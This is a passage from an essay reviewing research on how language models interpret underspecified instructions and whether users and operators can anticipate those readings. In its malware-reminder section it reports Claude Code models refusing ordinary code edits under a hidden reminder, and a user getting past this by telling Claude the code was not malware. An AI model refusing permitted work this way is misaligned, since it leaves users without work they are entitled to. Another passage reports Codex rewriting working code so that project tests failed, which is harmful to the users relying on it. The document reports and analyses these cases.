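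These results concern the abilities of models that are now old, and newer ones would pass most of the tests. But people may still reason about models the same way. If a user sees a model act on an unstated purpose once, it is natural to expect the same next time, even though the model may take the next instruction literally.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, came closer to a direct test. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. After the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

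The volunteers' accuracy depended heavily on the follow-up question. When it changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", they predicted the model's answer correctly 82% of the time. Many assumed that the model would give the same answer, and it usually did. When the follow-up overturned an assumption in the original question, only 36% of the predictions were right, which is worse than chance. One volunteer said that the explanation relied on all the conditions holding, and that the follow-up had changed one.

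The study was small and used an old model, and a yes-or-no answer is much simpler than a decision about what to do with an instruction. Still, it suggests that people can predict a model well in cases similar to one they have just seen, and that asking a model to explain itself may make them more confident but not much more accurate. A drafter also needs to predict less familiar cases, such as the rabbit.

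### Learning in ten tries

Users don't have to predict correctly at first how a model will read them if they can learn quickly from the results. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that they can. In its December 2023 experiment, each participant saw a picture and wrote prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. Participants had at least ten tries and could win a bonus for a close match. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, but no participant knew which model they had. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

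The DALL-E 3 group produced closer matches. To find out why, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. They could then split the improvement into two parts:

- gain from the better model = old prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 2
- gain from better-suited prompts = new prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 3

On a computed measure of similarity to the target picture, the first part was 0.0084 and the second 0.0079, out of a total of 0.0164 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). About half of the improvement therefore came from what people wrote. Their prompts for DALL-E 3 were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. These longer prompts showed no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2, which suggests that the writers had adapted to the particular model they were using. The total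 improvement was modest, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

Jahani and colleagues found no clear sign that skilled participants gained more from adapting than unskilled ones. Participants saw that the model used extra detail, so they supplied more. They didn't need to know how image generators work, or even which one they were using, to do this.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting at the time, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached the image generator. Participants didn't know this. They still did better than the DALL-E 2 group, but the rewriting eliminated 58% of the benefit of the better model. Participants wanted a particular picture, and GPT-4 often added details they hadn't asked for or slightly changed their meaning. Those changes might have helped someone who wanted any attractive picture. The hidden rewriting also made it harder to learn, because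 a participant who changed one word could not know whether a difference in the image came from that word or from GPT-4's revision.

The experiment shows how fast people can adapt to a model that is new to them. No participant had to switch from one model to another, so it doesn't show how easily people unlearn a habit that has stopped working. The skill they learned was also fairly simple, since adding detail is easier than discovering that a model treats a list as complete.

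### What stops people from learning

The participants had a great advantage over most users, because the target picture stayed on the screen beside their attempts and they could see if a chair was the wrong colour. A tenant who asks a chatbot to list the risks in a lease has nothing to compare the answer with. If the model takes "risks" to mean financial ones and leaves out a clause about access to the flat, the list will look complete. The tenant would have to read the lease closely to notice the omission, which is what they were using the chatbot to avoid.

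People can miss even obvious failures. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, for example when a website blocked Operator as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. These were technical faults rather than misreadings, but a person who overlooks a frozen screen could easily overlook a task that the agent has narrowed without telling them.

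A user who does notice a problem may draw the wrong lesson. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes a trial run in which 28 people asked a chatbot about a topic. One person treated its long answers as fixed and never asked it to be brief. Another, who still didn't understand the topic afterwards, blamed themselves and didn't consider that the chatbot might have explained it badly. These are only two people, but neither would have learned anything about how the model responds to instructions.

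Chance also makes the lessons less reliable. The same prompt can produce different results, which is why Jahani and colleagues generated ten images for every prompt and averaged their scores. An ordinary user sees only one result and, if it is good, may credit a phrase that made no difference and keep using it.

With agents, feedback can also come late. A professional in the study by Petridis and colleagues compared a long AI task to steering a Mars rover, where you press a button and wait 18 minutes to see whether it was the wrong one. Participants in the image experiment could test ten ideas in about 20 minutes, while someone who leaves an agent working overnight tests only one. By morning the agent has made dozens of choices, so if the report is disappointing, the user may not be able to tell whether the cause was a particular sentence in the instructions or something they left out.

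The developers' guides show that a new release can reverse a model's habit just after users have learned to work around it. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who fit their prompts too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

Mistaken beliefs about memory can add to the confusion. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, reviews research on people's informal theories of AI and cites evidence that users misunderstand what chatbots store and reuse. A model doesn't retrain itself during a conversation, although a product may save notes for later. Suppose a chatbot reformats only part of a document on Monday, and the user tells it to apply formatting changes to the whole document and assumes it will remember. If the product doesn't save the correction, the chatbot will again reformat only part of the document when the user makes a similar request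 on Friday. The user may conclude that the model is erratic, although it interpreted both requests the same way.

### "No, I meant all of them"

On one view, ordinary users don't need to study a model's interpretive habits in advance. People talk with strangers every day without studying them first, because they share a language and can correct misunderstandings. Developers train models on enormous amounts of ordinary writing, so a user who speaks plainly already knows most of what they need. If the model puts only the first section's dates in bold, the user can type "no, I meant all of them" and have the rest in seconds. A legislature can't correct a court that quickly, so it has far more reason to learn the canons in advance.

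This is right for much of what people do with chatbots. It works when the user can see the whole result, judge it at a glance and change it easily, as with a short email or a translation into a language they can read. The large share of continuing messages in Šekrst and Karlić's sample is consistent with this, although many of those messages must be new requests rather than corrections. The image experiment also supports it, because people with no training improved their prompts within a single session.

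However, people who share a language can still disagree on what to do about a gap, as the almost even split over the rabbit in the survey of Americans shows. When competent speakers disagree that much about a sentence, a user can't tell from their own sense of English how the model will read it. Similarly, in the study of agents, someone who knew little about bats asked for a slide deck about them without saying who would be speaking, and got a series of photographs with hardly any text, which would have suited an expert speaker.

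That user at least saw the problem, but another participant described gaps that neither the user nor the model notices in time, because the missing fact seems too obvious to mention: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". A follow-up message can't correct a mistake nobody has noticed, but a model that asks questions before it starts would catch some of these gaps.

Correcting a model can also take skill that some users lack. Some users in the same study knew that they wanted "better images" or slides that were "less text-heavy" but struggled to describe what that meant. Several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One said that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the seven other slides. If an agent has already sent an email or paid for a nonrefundable flight, a correction in the next message comes too late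 to stop it.

Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that users meet the knowledge condition. A user who has to add "all of them" evidently didn't know how the model would interpret the first wording. Quick correction only reduces the harm from not knowing, and it helps least in long, unattended tasks, where even the experienced professionals were relying on untested beliefs.

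## What does it cost when a reader assumes knowledge the writer lacks?

Readers have beliefs about writers too, and those beliefs affect how they interpret an omission. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants explained in writing why a speaker who looked in a refrigerator reported "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants blamed inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker of English.

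A model can misjudge its users in a similar way. If it applies instructions only to the items they mention, and treats users as if they know this, it will interpret a request that mentions one table as a request to change only that table. If the user doesn't know about this habit, their not mentioning the other tables is much weaker evidence that they want those tables left alone. The harm depends on how many users know about the habit and how serious each kind of misreading is.

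### Working backwards from a word

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed a simple account of how listeners draw such conclusions, which researchers now call the rational speech act model. The listener assumes that the speaker chose an informative word, and works backwards to what the speaker probably meant:

P(meaning | word) = P(word | meaning) × P(meaning) / Σ P(word | m′) × P(m′)

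P(meaning) is how likely the meaning was before the speaker said anything, and P(word | meaning) is how likely a speaker with that meaning would be to choose that word. The denominator sums over every possible meaning m′ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A speaker is thinking of one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". In the model, speakers prefer words that fit fewer objects. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. If the two blue objects were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the speaker means the square is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably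 have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman asked 263 people to bet on which object a speaker meant in small puzzles like this. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average bets.

Suppose the speaker is a toddler who doesn't know the word "circle". The toddler will always say "blue" for the blue circle, so the same calculation gives a 67% chance that "blue" means the circle. A listener who assumes the toddler knows all the words will pick the square and be wrong two times out of three, more often than if they tossed a coin.

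People make allowances for speakers who seem to use words unreliably. According to Wu and Cai, someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally looks at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because "tall" suggests a contrast. In one experiment, this effect disappeared when participants were told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and the speaker also kept misnaming objects.

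Listeners who allow for a speaker's mistakes can also give too little weight to words the speaker got right. In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, listeners first clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa. They then heard "click the ferry", which sounds like "click the fairy" in the local dialect. The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners were more likely to click on the mermaid if the speaker was non-native and had made mistakes earlier.

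### Robots that expect a lesson

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines which of these mistakes is worse when a robot learns what people want by watching them. In its example, the robot knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who doesn't mind the grass and is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will walk on it.

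Suppose the person stays on the pavement. A robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed it if it were allowed. A robot that doesn't expect teaching, starting from even odds, concludes only that there is a two-in-three chance that the grass is forbidden. Milli and Dragan call these robots "pedagogic" and "literal". By "literal" they mean that the robot doesn't treat the person's choice as a message, which is different from the sense used earlier.

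They prove that one mismatch is never better than the other, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The robot that expects teaching is the best possible partner for a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the other robot.
2. Teachers choose their behaviour to help the robot that doesn't expect teaching, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching.
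3. The robot that doesn't expect teaching is the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching, so with such a person it does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching.

The worst of the four combinations therefore pairs a robot that expects to be taught with a person who isn't teaching. This holds for any task where the robot and the person share a goal, as long as each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects.

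Real people might not fit either description, so Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some participants played only for points. Others knew they would earn a bonus based on the score of a learner who would watch them and then play on a different grid. Milli and Dragan then had each type of robot guess the rules from what the participants did.

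As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were just playing than the other robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the other robot also did slightly better than the one that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the theory assumes, the robot that expected teaching did better.

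Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the supposed teachers weren't teaching much. The theory's description of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In a simulation with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. Even after that drop, the robot that expected teaching should have been the more accurate of the two. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also differ from the theory in other, unidentified ways.

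Giving the robot a more accurate description of people didn't help either. A description can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse guesses about their goals. In Milli and Dragan's small example, the less accurate description gives better guesses because its error happens to offset a wrong assumption about how common each goal is.

The proof doesn't depend on the coloured tiles, which are very different from written instructions. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about people. Simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) also suggest that clear wording can matter more than a sophisticated listener. When the speaker used few words, a simple listener picked the right picture 80.5% of the time and a more sophisticated one 81.2%.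 When the speaker was more explicit, both scored about 85.5%.

### Options the person never considered

A user who writes "the first table" may never have thought about the other tables. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that wrongly assume a person considered an option and rejected it. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

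In simulations, this kind of mistake typically did no harm, because the robot chose the same actions anyway. But in the worst cases, the robot came to believe the opposite of what it should have. One simulated person had to show a robot a good route through a grid with lava in it, and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route to show would have avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had rejected that route, and so badly misjudged what the person cared about.

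A person with limited knowledge isn't necessarily hard to understand. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of flawed decision-makers in simulations, including one who looks only a few steps ahead. Robots that knew which flaw a person had could still work out fairly well what that person wanted. Wrongly assuming that everyone was roughly rational did far more damage than the flaws did.

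### One table or all of them?

For example, a user who has a report with several tables might tell a model to "use metric units in the first table". The model can read this narrowly and change only that table, or broadly and change them all.

Of 400 users with such a report, 300 want every table changed and 100 want only the first changed. Informed users know that the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next, so those who want every table changed write this sentence alone 5% of the time. Uninformed users who want every table changed write it alone 70% of the time, perhaps because the first table is the one on the screen and they expect the model to continue. Users who want only the first table changed write it alone 95% of the time, informed or not.

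If no user is informed, 210 of the 300 who want every table changed write the sentence, and so do 95 of the 100 who want one. The chance that a user who wrote it meant every table is 210/305, or 0.69. If all users are informed, only 15 of the 300 write it, and the chance falls to 15/110, or 0.14. For any share *s* of informed users, the formula from the rational speech act model gives:

P(every table | sentence) = 0.75*q* / (0.75*q* + 0.25 × 0.95), where *q* = 0.05*s* + 0.70(1 − *s*)

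The two meanings are equally likely when 210 − 195*s* = 95, which makes *s* about 59%. The user more likely meant every table if *s* is lower than that, and only the first table if it is higher.

Suppose 20% of users are informed. Then 171 of the users who wrote the sentence meant every table and 95 meant one, so the chance that a user meant every table is 64%. A model that assumes everyone is informed will put that chance at 14%, change one table, and be wrong 64% of the time.

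The example also matches Milli and Dragan's ranking. If the model understands everyone who writes something more explicit, it misreads 15 of 400 informed users when it reads narrowly and 95 when it reads broadly. With 400 uninformed users, it again misreads 95 when it reads broadly, but reading narrowly, which treats these users as informed, gives the worst result, with 210 misread.

Nobody has measured the share of informed users, but the evidence on how people write prompts gives little reason to think it is high. An exact figure may not be necessary. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in a robot's assumptions about people can, in specially constructed cases, make its conclusions about their goals arbitrarily wrong. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the conclusions grows only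 in proportion to the error in the assumptions. In the table example, if both misreadings are equally harmful, a model will choose the same reading for any estimate of the share from 0 to 58%.

### When the mistakes don't cost the same

Suppose a user asks a model to convert the measurements in a document. If the model reads the request too narrowly, some tables stay in feet and inches, and the user can ask for the rest. If it reads the request too broadly, it changes tables that the user wanted left alone, and where those tables quote a supplier's exact measurements and the model replaces them with rounded figures, the user has to work out what changed and restore it.

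Suppose wrongly changing only the first table (the narrow reading) has a loss of 1, and wrongly changing all the tables (the broad reading) has a loss of *c*. If 20% of users are informed, the expected loss is 0.64 for the narrow reading and 0.36*c* for the broad one, so the two are equal when *c* is about 1.8. If *c* is higher, the model should change only the first table, even though the user probably meant all of them. An undo button could bring *c* below 1.8 and make the broad reading better.

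The table gives the same threshold for other shares of informed users. Its last column shows the largest loss worth accepting to ask the user, if each misreading causes a loss of 1.

| Share of users informed | Chance the user meant every table | Narrow reading is better if a wrong broad one costs more than | Most worth paying to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
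| 59% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

When the harm from a wrong broad reading exceeds 2.2, the narrow reading is better even if no user has heard of the convention. Caution about damage then justifies sticking to the words, but it doesn't show that the user chose the result by leaving the other tables out. The best reading therefore depends on both the share of informed users and how harmful or reversible each mistake is.

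### What a question is worth

Asking "just the first table, or all of them?" removes the uncertainty, but the user has to stop and answer. A question is worth at most the expected loss from the model's better guess without asking. With 20% of users informed and a loss of 1 for either mistake, that is 0.36. It rises to 0.64 if the loss from a wrong broad reading is 1.8, and then stops rising, because the model can always avoid the worse mistake by changing only one table.

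In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call this quantity expected regret and find that it helps explain when people ask questions. In one experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask for clarification in situations such as fetching a pot from one of several closed cabinets. Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when a request could mean more than one thing, but by only 4 or 5 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People seem to respond to both, but more to the uncertainty than to the stakes.

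Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a similar rule into AI agents. Before each question, the agent estimates how much the possible answers would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. They tested the rule on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. Across all tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

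Asking looks less worthwhile when the user can easily correct the model afterwards. In the table example, if answering a question and typing the correction "all of them" each take one short message, both count as about 1 unit of effort. Every user has to send that message if the model always asks, but only 64% do if it changes just the first table, so it should go ahead without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant designed to make this comparison. When users could easily correct its answers, its calculations often showed no advantage in asking a question over answering at once and waiting for a correction.

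However, another AI model played the users in that study, and it had full information about what the user wanted. Real users miss mistakes. If someone sends a client the report with half the tables still in inches, the harm from the narrow misreading may be twenty times the burden of answering a question. That burden is then only 0.05 on the scale used here, so the model should ask.

### Do models allow for who is speaking?

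Some evidence suggests that language models overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict which of two gambles a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it about monkeys. These models are old, and choosing a gamble is not much like writing an instruction. But a model that overestimates how carefully people choose bets might make the same mistake about their wording.

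Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, came closer to testing instructions. Models built structures from coloured blocks, following instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The models could always fill Pia's gaps correctly by repeating the colour or height of the previous stack, but the same inference was right in only 4 of 12 cases with Lisa.

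A builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Asking and then building correctly gained 5 points, so a builder should ask whenever a guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. A builder who understood both speakers would ask Lisa about every gap and never question Pia.

None of the three models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every gap, averaging 11.75 questions to Pia and 12 to Lisa. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 8.5 to Pia and 9.5 to Lisa. In a separate test without questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had reported clearly lower confidence when filling Lisa's gaps than Pia's. They could therefore detect the difference, but didn't use it when deciding whether to ask. In a similar experiment, people who asked at least one question asked about 37% of Lisa's instructions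 and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered their questions.

Afterwards, the models correctly described Pia's instructions as easier to follow. But they also described Lisa as leaving out information more often, although both speakers had left out the same amount.

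## Can operators and prompt engineers draft on users' behalf?

Few citizens draft statutes, and laws don't depend on citizens knowing the canons. Even members of Congress rely on the professional drafters in the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel. The U.S. Code directs the House office to help members achieve "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies" and to stay impartial about those policies. The office says it works with members to understand what they want, then puts it into legally effective language. The Senate office upholds attorney-client privilege, so senators can be frank about what a bill is for.

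Users of AI products might rely on drafters in the same way. Suppose the airline with the help assistant employs a prompt engineer, who reads the developer's guide, tests several wordings of the assistant's instructions on a few hundred sample questions, and corrects the habits that cause trouble. A traveller who types "can I change my flight?" doesn't need to know that a model may treat a question as a request to act, because the engineer has corrected for this. The operator also chooses the model, can keep using it for months, and sees far more conversations than any traveller does. If it is enough for somebody on the writer's side to know the conventions, operators could meet the knowledge condition for millions of people who will never read a prompting guide.

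This works only if the operator's text has the effects the operator expects, and if the operator wants what the user wants.

### The drafter's tools

The system prompt is the most common tool for drafting on users' behalf. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies and found that they consist mostly of operational detail, such as which tools to use and how to format answers, rather than statements about values or refusals. Most of this is detail that an operator would know and a user would not.

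Programmers also write project instruction files, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. These are usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. A file might give the command that runs the project's tests and the team's style rules, so that nobody has to repeat them in each request. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such a file.

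A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the agent opens only when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections.

Other software rewrites the user's own prompt before the model receives it. This seems closest to what legislative counsel do, because it starts from a particular person's request. But a member of Congress can read the draft bill and send it back. Participants in the image experiment described earlier never saw GPT-4's revisions, and those revisions removed more than half of the benefit of the better model.

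All of these tools produce text that a model must interpret. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically, because instructions in CLAUDE.md are only "advisory". A hook that blocks changes to a folder works regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. But hooks can enforce only rules that a programmer can state exactly, which excludes most of what users leave unsaid.

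### Do the files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the instruction files the projects' developers had written. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files the agents generated for themselves slightly lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%.

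The agents did respond to the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. The developers could therefore predict how an agent would respond to a line of text, as anyone drafting against a convention must. But the response didn't make the agents much better at solving the problem.

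In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that agents in the runs that nearly passed had made engineering mistakes, which no fact in an instruction file would have prevented. That would explain why pass rates changed little with a file. Claude Code went from 53.3% without one to 55.6% with one, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study covered only 17 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude ran the suite 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without the file. That would save the user time without changing the pass rate. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found savings, with average completion time falling by about 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the higher costs found by Gloaguen and colleagues, who used different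 agents and tasks.

Skills have produced larger gains, at least when experts wrote them. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks and found that these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more about programming. When agents wrote their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills.

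*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found much less benefit within software engineering. Of 98 skills, 92 had no detectable effect, four helped and two did harm. The worst, a guide to a Python technique for running tasks concurrently, lowered the pass rate from 83% to 66%. The researchers attribute such losses to broad guides interfering with narrow tasks. An operator who adds expert advice for the average user can worsen the results for a user who needs only a small part of it.

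None of these studies measured whether users got what they meant. They checked the finished work against fixed tests. Gloaguen and colleagues first had a model rewrite vague problem reports as detailed specifications, which made the tests fair but removed the gaps that a good drafter might have filled. A line such as "this team prefers small changes" could prevent many misreadings without affecting the pass rate.

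### Instructions that go out of date

Someone has to maintain whatever an operator or team writes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never been changed after they were added.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file by building 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code followed another. For example, the file might call for reporting messages with "print", which only displays them, even though the team's code had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in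 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a hidden command on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, an old line about "print" outranks the team's current practice, even though its author was only describing the code as it was then.

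Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed, raised the share of choices that did so from 4.2% to 91.4%. But users have to know about agents' habit of favoring the documentation to add the sentence, and having someone else draft for them was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Xu and Wu suggest that the makers of coding agents add the sentence to their system prompts instead. That would help in projects like these, where the instruction file was always the outdated source, but it would backfire for a team that had just chosen a new convention and hadn't yet updated its old code.

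Outdated lines in instruction files can also do damage that nobody notices. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real examples, including a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests, although the computer reported success. The agents soon found the right folder and fixed nearly every bug, though Sonnet needed about two extra steps per run. The other two lines caused no detectable extra effort. But no agent corrected an instruction file, so the next user would run into the same problem.

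An instruction can also go out of date when the model changes, even if the project doesn't. Anthropic warns that detailed older instructions, including skills, can make Claude Fable 5's work worse. An operator can find out which ones to delete only by running the same tasks with and without each one.

Even the company that trains the model can get this wrong. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) said Opus 4.7 was less wordy by default than Opus 4.6. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* called the model "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. Both may be true, since the first post also says the model gives short answers to simple questions and long ones to open-ended ones. But an operator who read only one of the posts could easily draft for the wrong problem.

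According to the second post, Anthropic tried to reduce the wordiness by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing found no harm, and the line went out with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found that this line had lowered performance on one test by 3%. It withdrew the line on April 20. It has since promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, an amount of testing that a small business with one prompt engineer could hardly match.

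### The malware reminder

In April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code was refusing to make ordinary edits. The rentierdigital blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* traces the refusals to a reminder about malware that Claude Code attached to files as the model read them. In one complaint it collects, a programmer had given parts of a job to five subagents, which are separate runs of a model working for a main agent. Two finished the work and three refused, citing their instructions.

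The post attributes the problem to the reminder's command that the model "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Taken alone, this sentence forbids changes to any file, though anyone who considers the reminder's purpose will apply it only to malware. According to the post, earlier models inferred that limit, but Opus 4.7 doesn't because it reads instructions more literally.

This fits what Anthropic has said about Opus 4.7, but the blogger inferred it and concedes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The blogger also mentions that Anthropic had marked the same bug as fixed in a version of Claude Code released before Opus 4.7, so the new model can't be the only cause. The literal reading also doesn't explain why two of the five subagents kept editing.

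Anthropic has confirmed a narrower problem. The release notes for version 2.1.117 of Claude Code include a fix for subagents "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning" when they ran a different model from the main agent. The notes don't mention refusals or the wording of the reminder.

Customers of other products reported similar trouble. In *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a programmer using Anthropic's Managed Agents service described Claude checking each file, concluding that the file was harmless, and then refusing to write code. Bolt, a service for building apps with AI, warned its customers that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign" and might not finish a task. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix. It did not attribute the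 problem to the reminder.

So the case is weaker evidence about literal reading than the blog post suggests, but better evidence of how little users can do about text they can't see. According to rentierdigital, the reminder also told the model not to mention it, so users whose requests were refused would look for the fault in what they had written. One person in the Hacker News discussion got past the problem by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware. That takes one sentence, but a user has to know about the reminder to think of it.

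### What the operator can't know

When a member of Congress asks for a ban on animals in markets, the drafter can ask whether the ban should cover guide dogs. An operator can't check a user's intent this way when writing the system prompt, because the user hasn't typed anything yet and the same prompt serves thousands of people who want different things.

The operator can still improve the model's guesses. In the example of the report with several tables, three-quarters of users wanted every table in metric units. A firm that builds a tool for engineers may know that nearly all of its users want this, and can say so in the system prompt. The model will then guess right more often, but the prompt doesn't show which few users meant only the first table.

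The operator can have the model ask users what they want instead of guessing. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code suggests that programmers planning a larger feature start with a brief description and ask Claude to interview them, because Claude may raise trade-offs they hadn't considered. An operator could put the same request in a system prompt. The user would then get something like the conversation between a member and a legislative drafter, but would have to answer the model's questions.

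### Whose side the drafter is on

An operator's instructions can also conflict with a user's clear request. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) explains that system prompts take precedence over what users write. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that says to "avoid generating content involving real public figures" and a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the model gives the system prompt priority, it should refuse, even though the operator was probably worried about faked quotations or scandal and might be happy to allow the essay. The problem comes from the operator's drafting. The student's request is already clear, and knowing more about the model's habits wouldn't improve it.

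Developers set some limits on operators. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against those users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This would protect the student, who could try another product. It does less for someone who gets a slightly narrower answer than they wanted, because the user may not notice that anything is missing and the model may not detect it either.

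Users of coding agents have more control. They can write their own instruction files and change the effort setting, and Claude Code by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands. These protections work only if people use them, and Anthropic admits that by the tenth request for approval, users are just clicking through. In March 2026, it lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium and explained the change inside the product. After users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added notices about how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium until the company reversed the decision in April.

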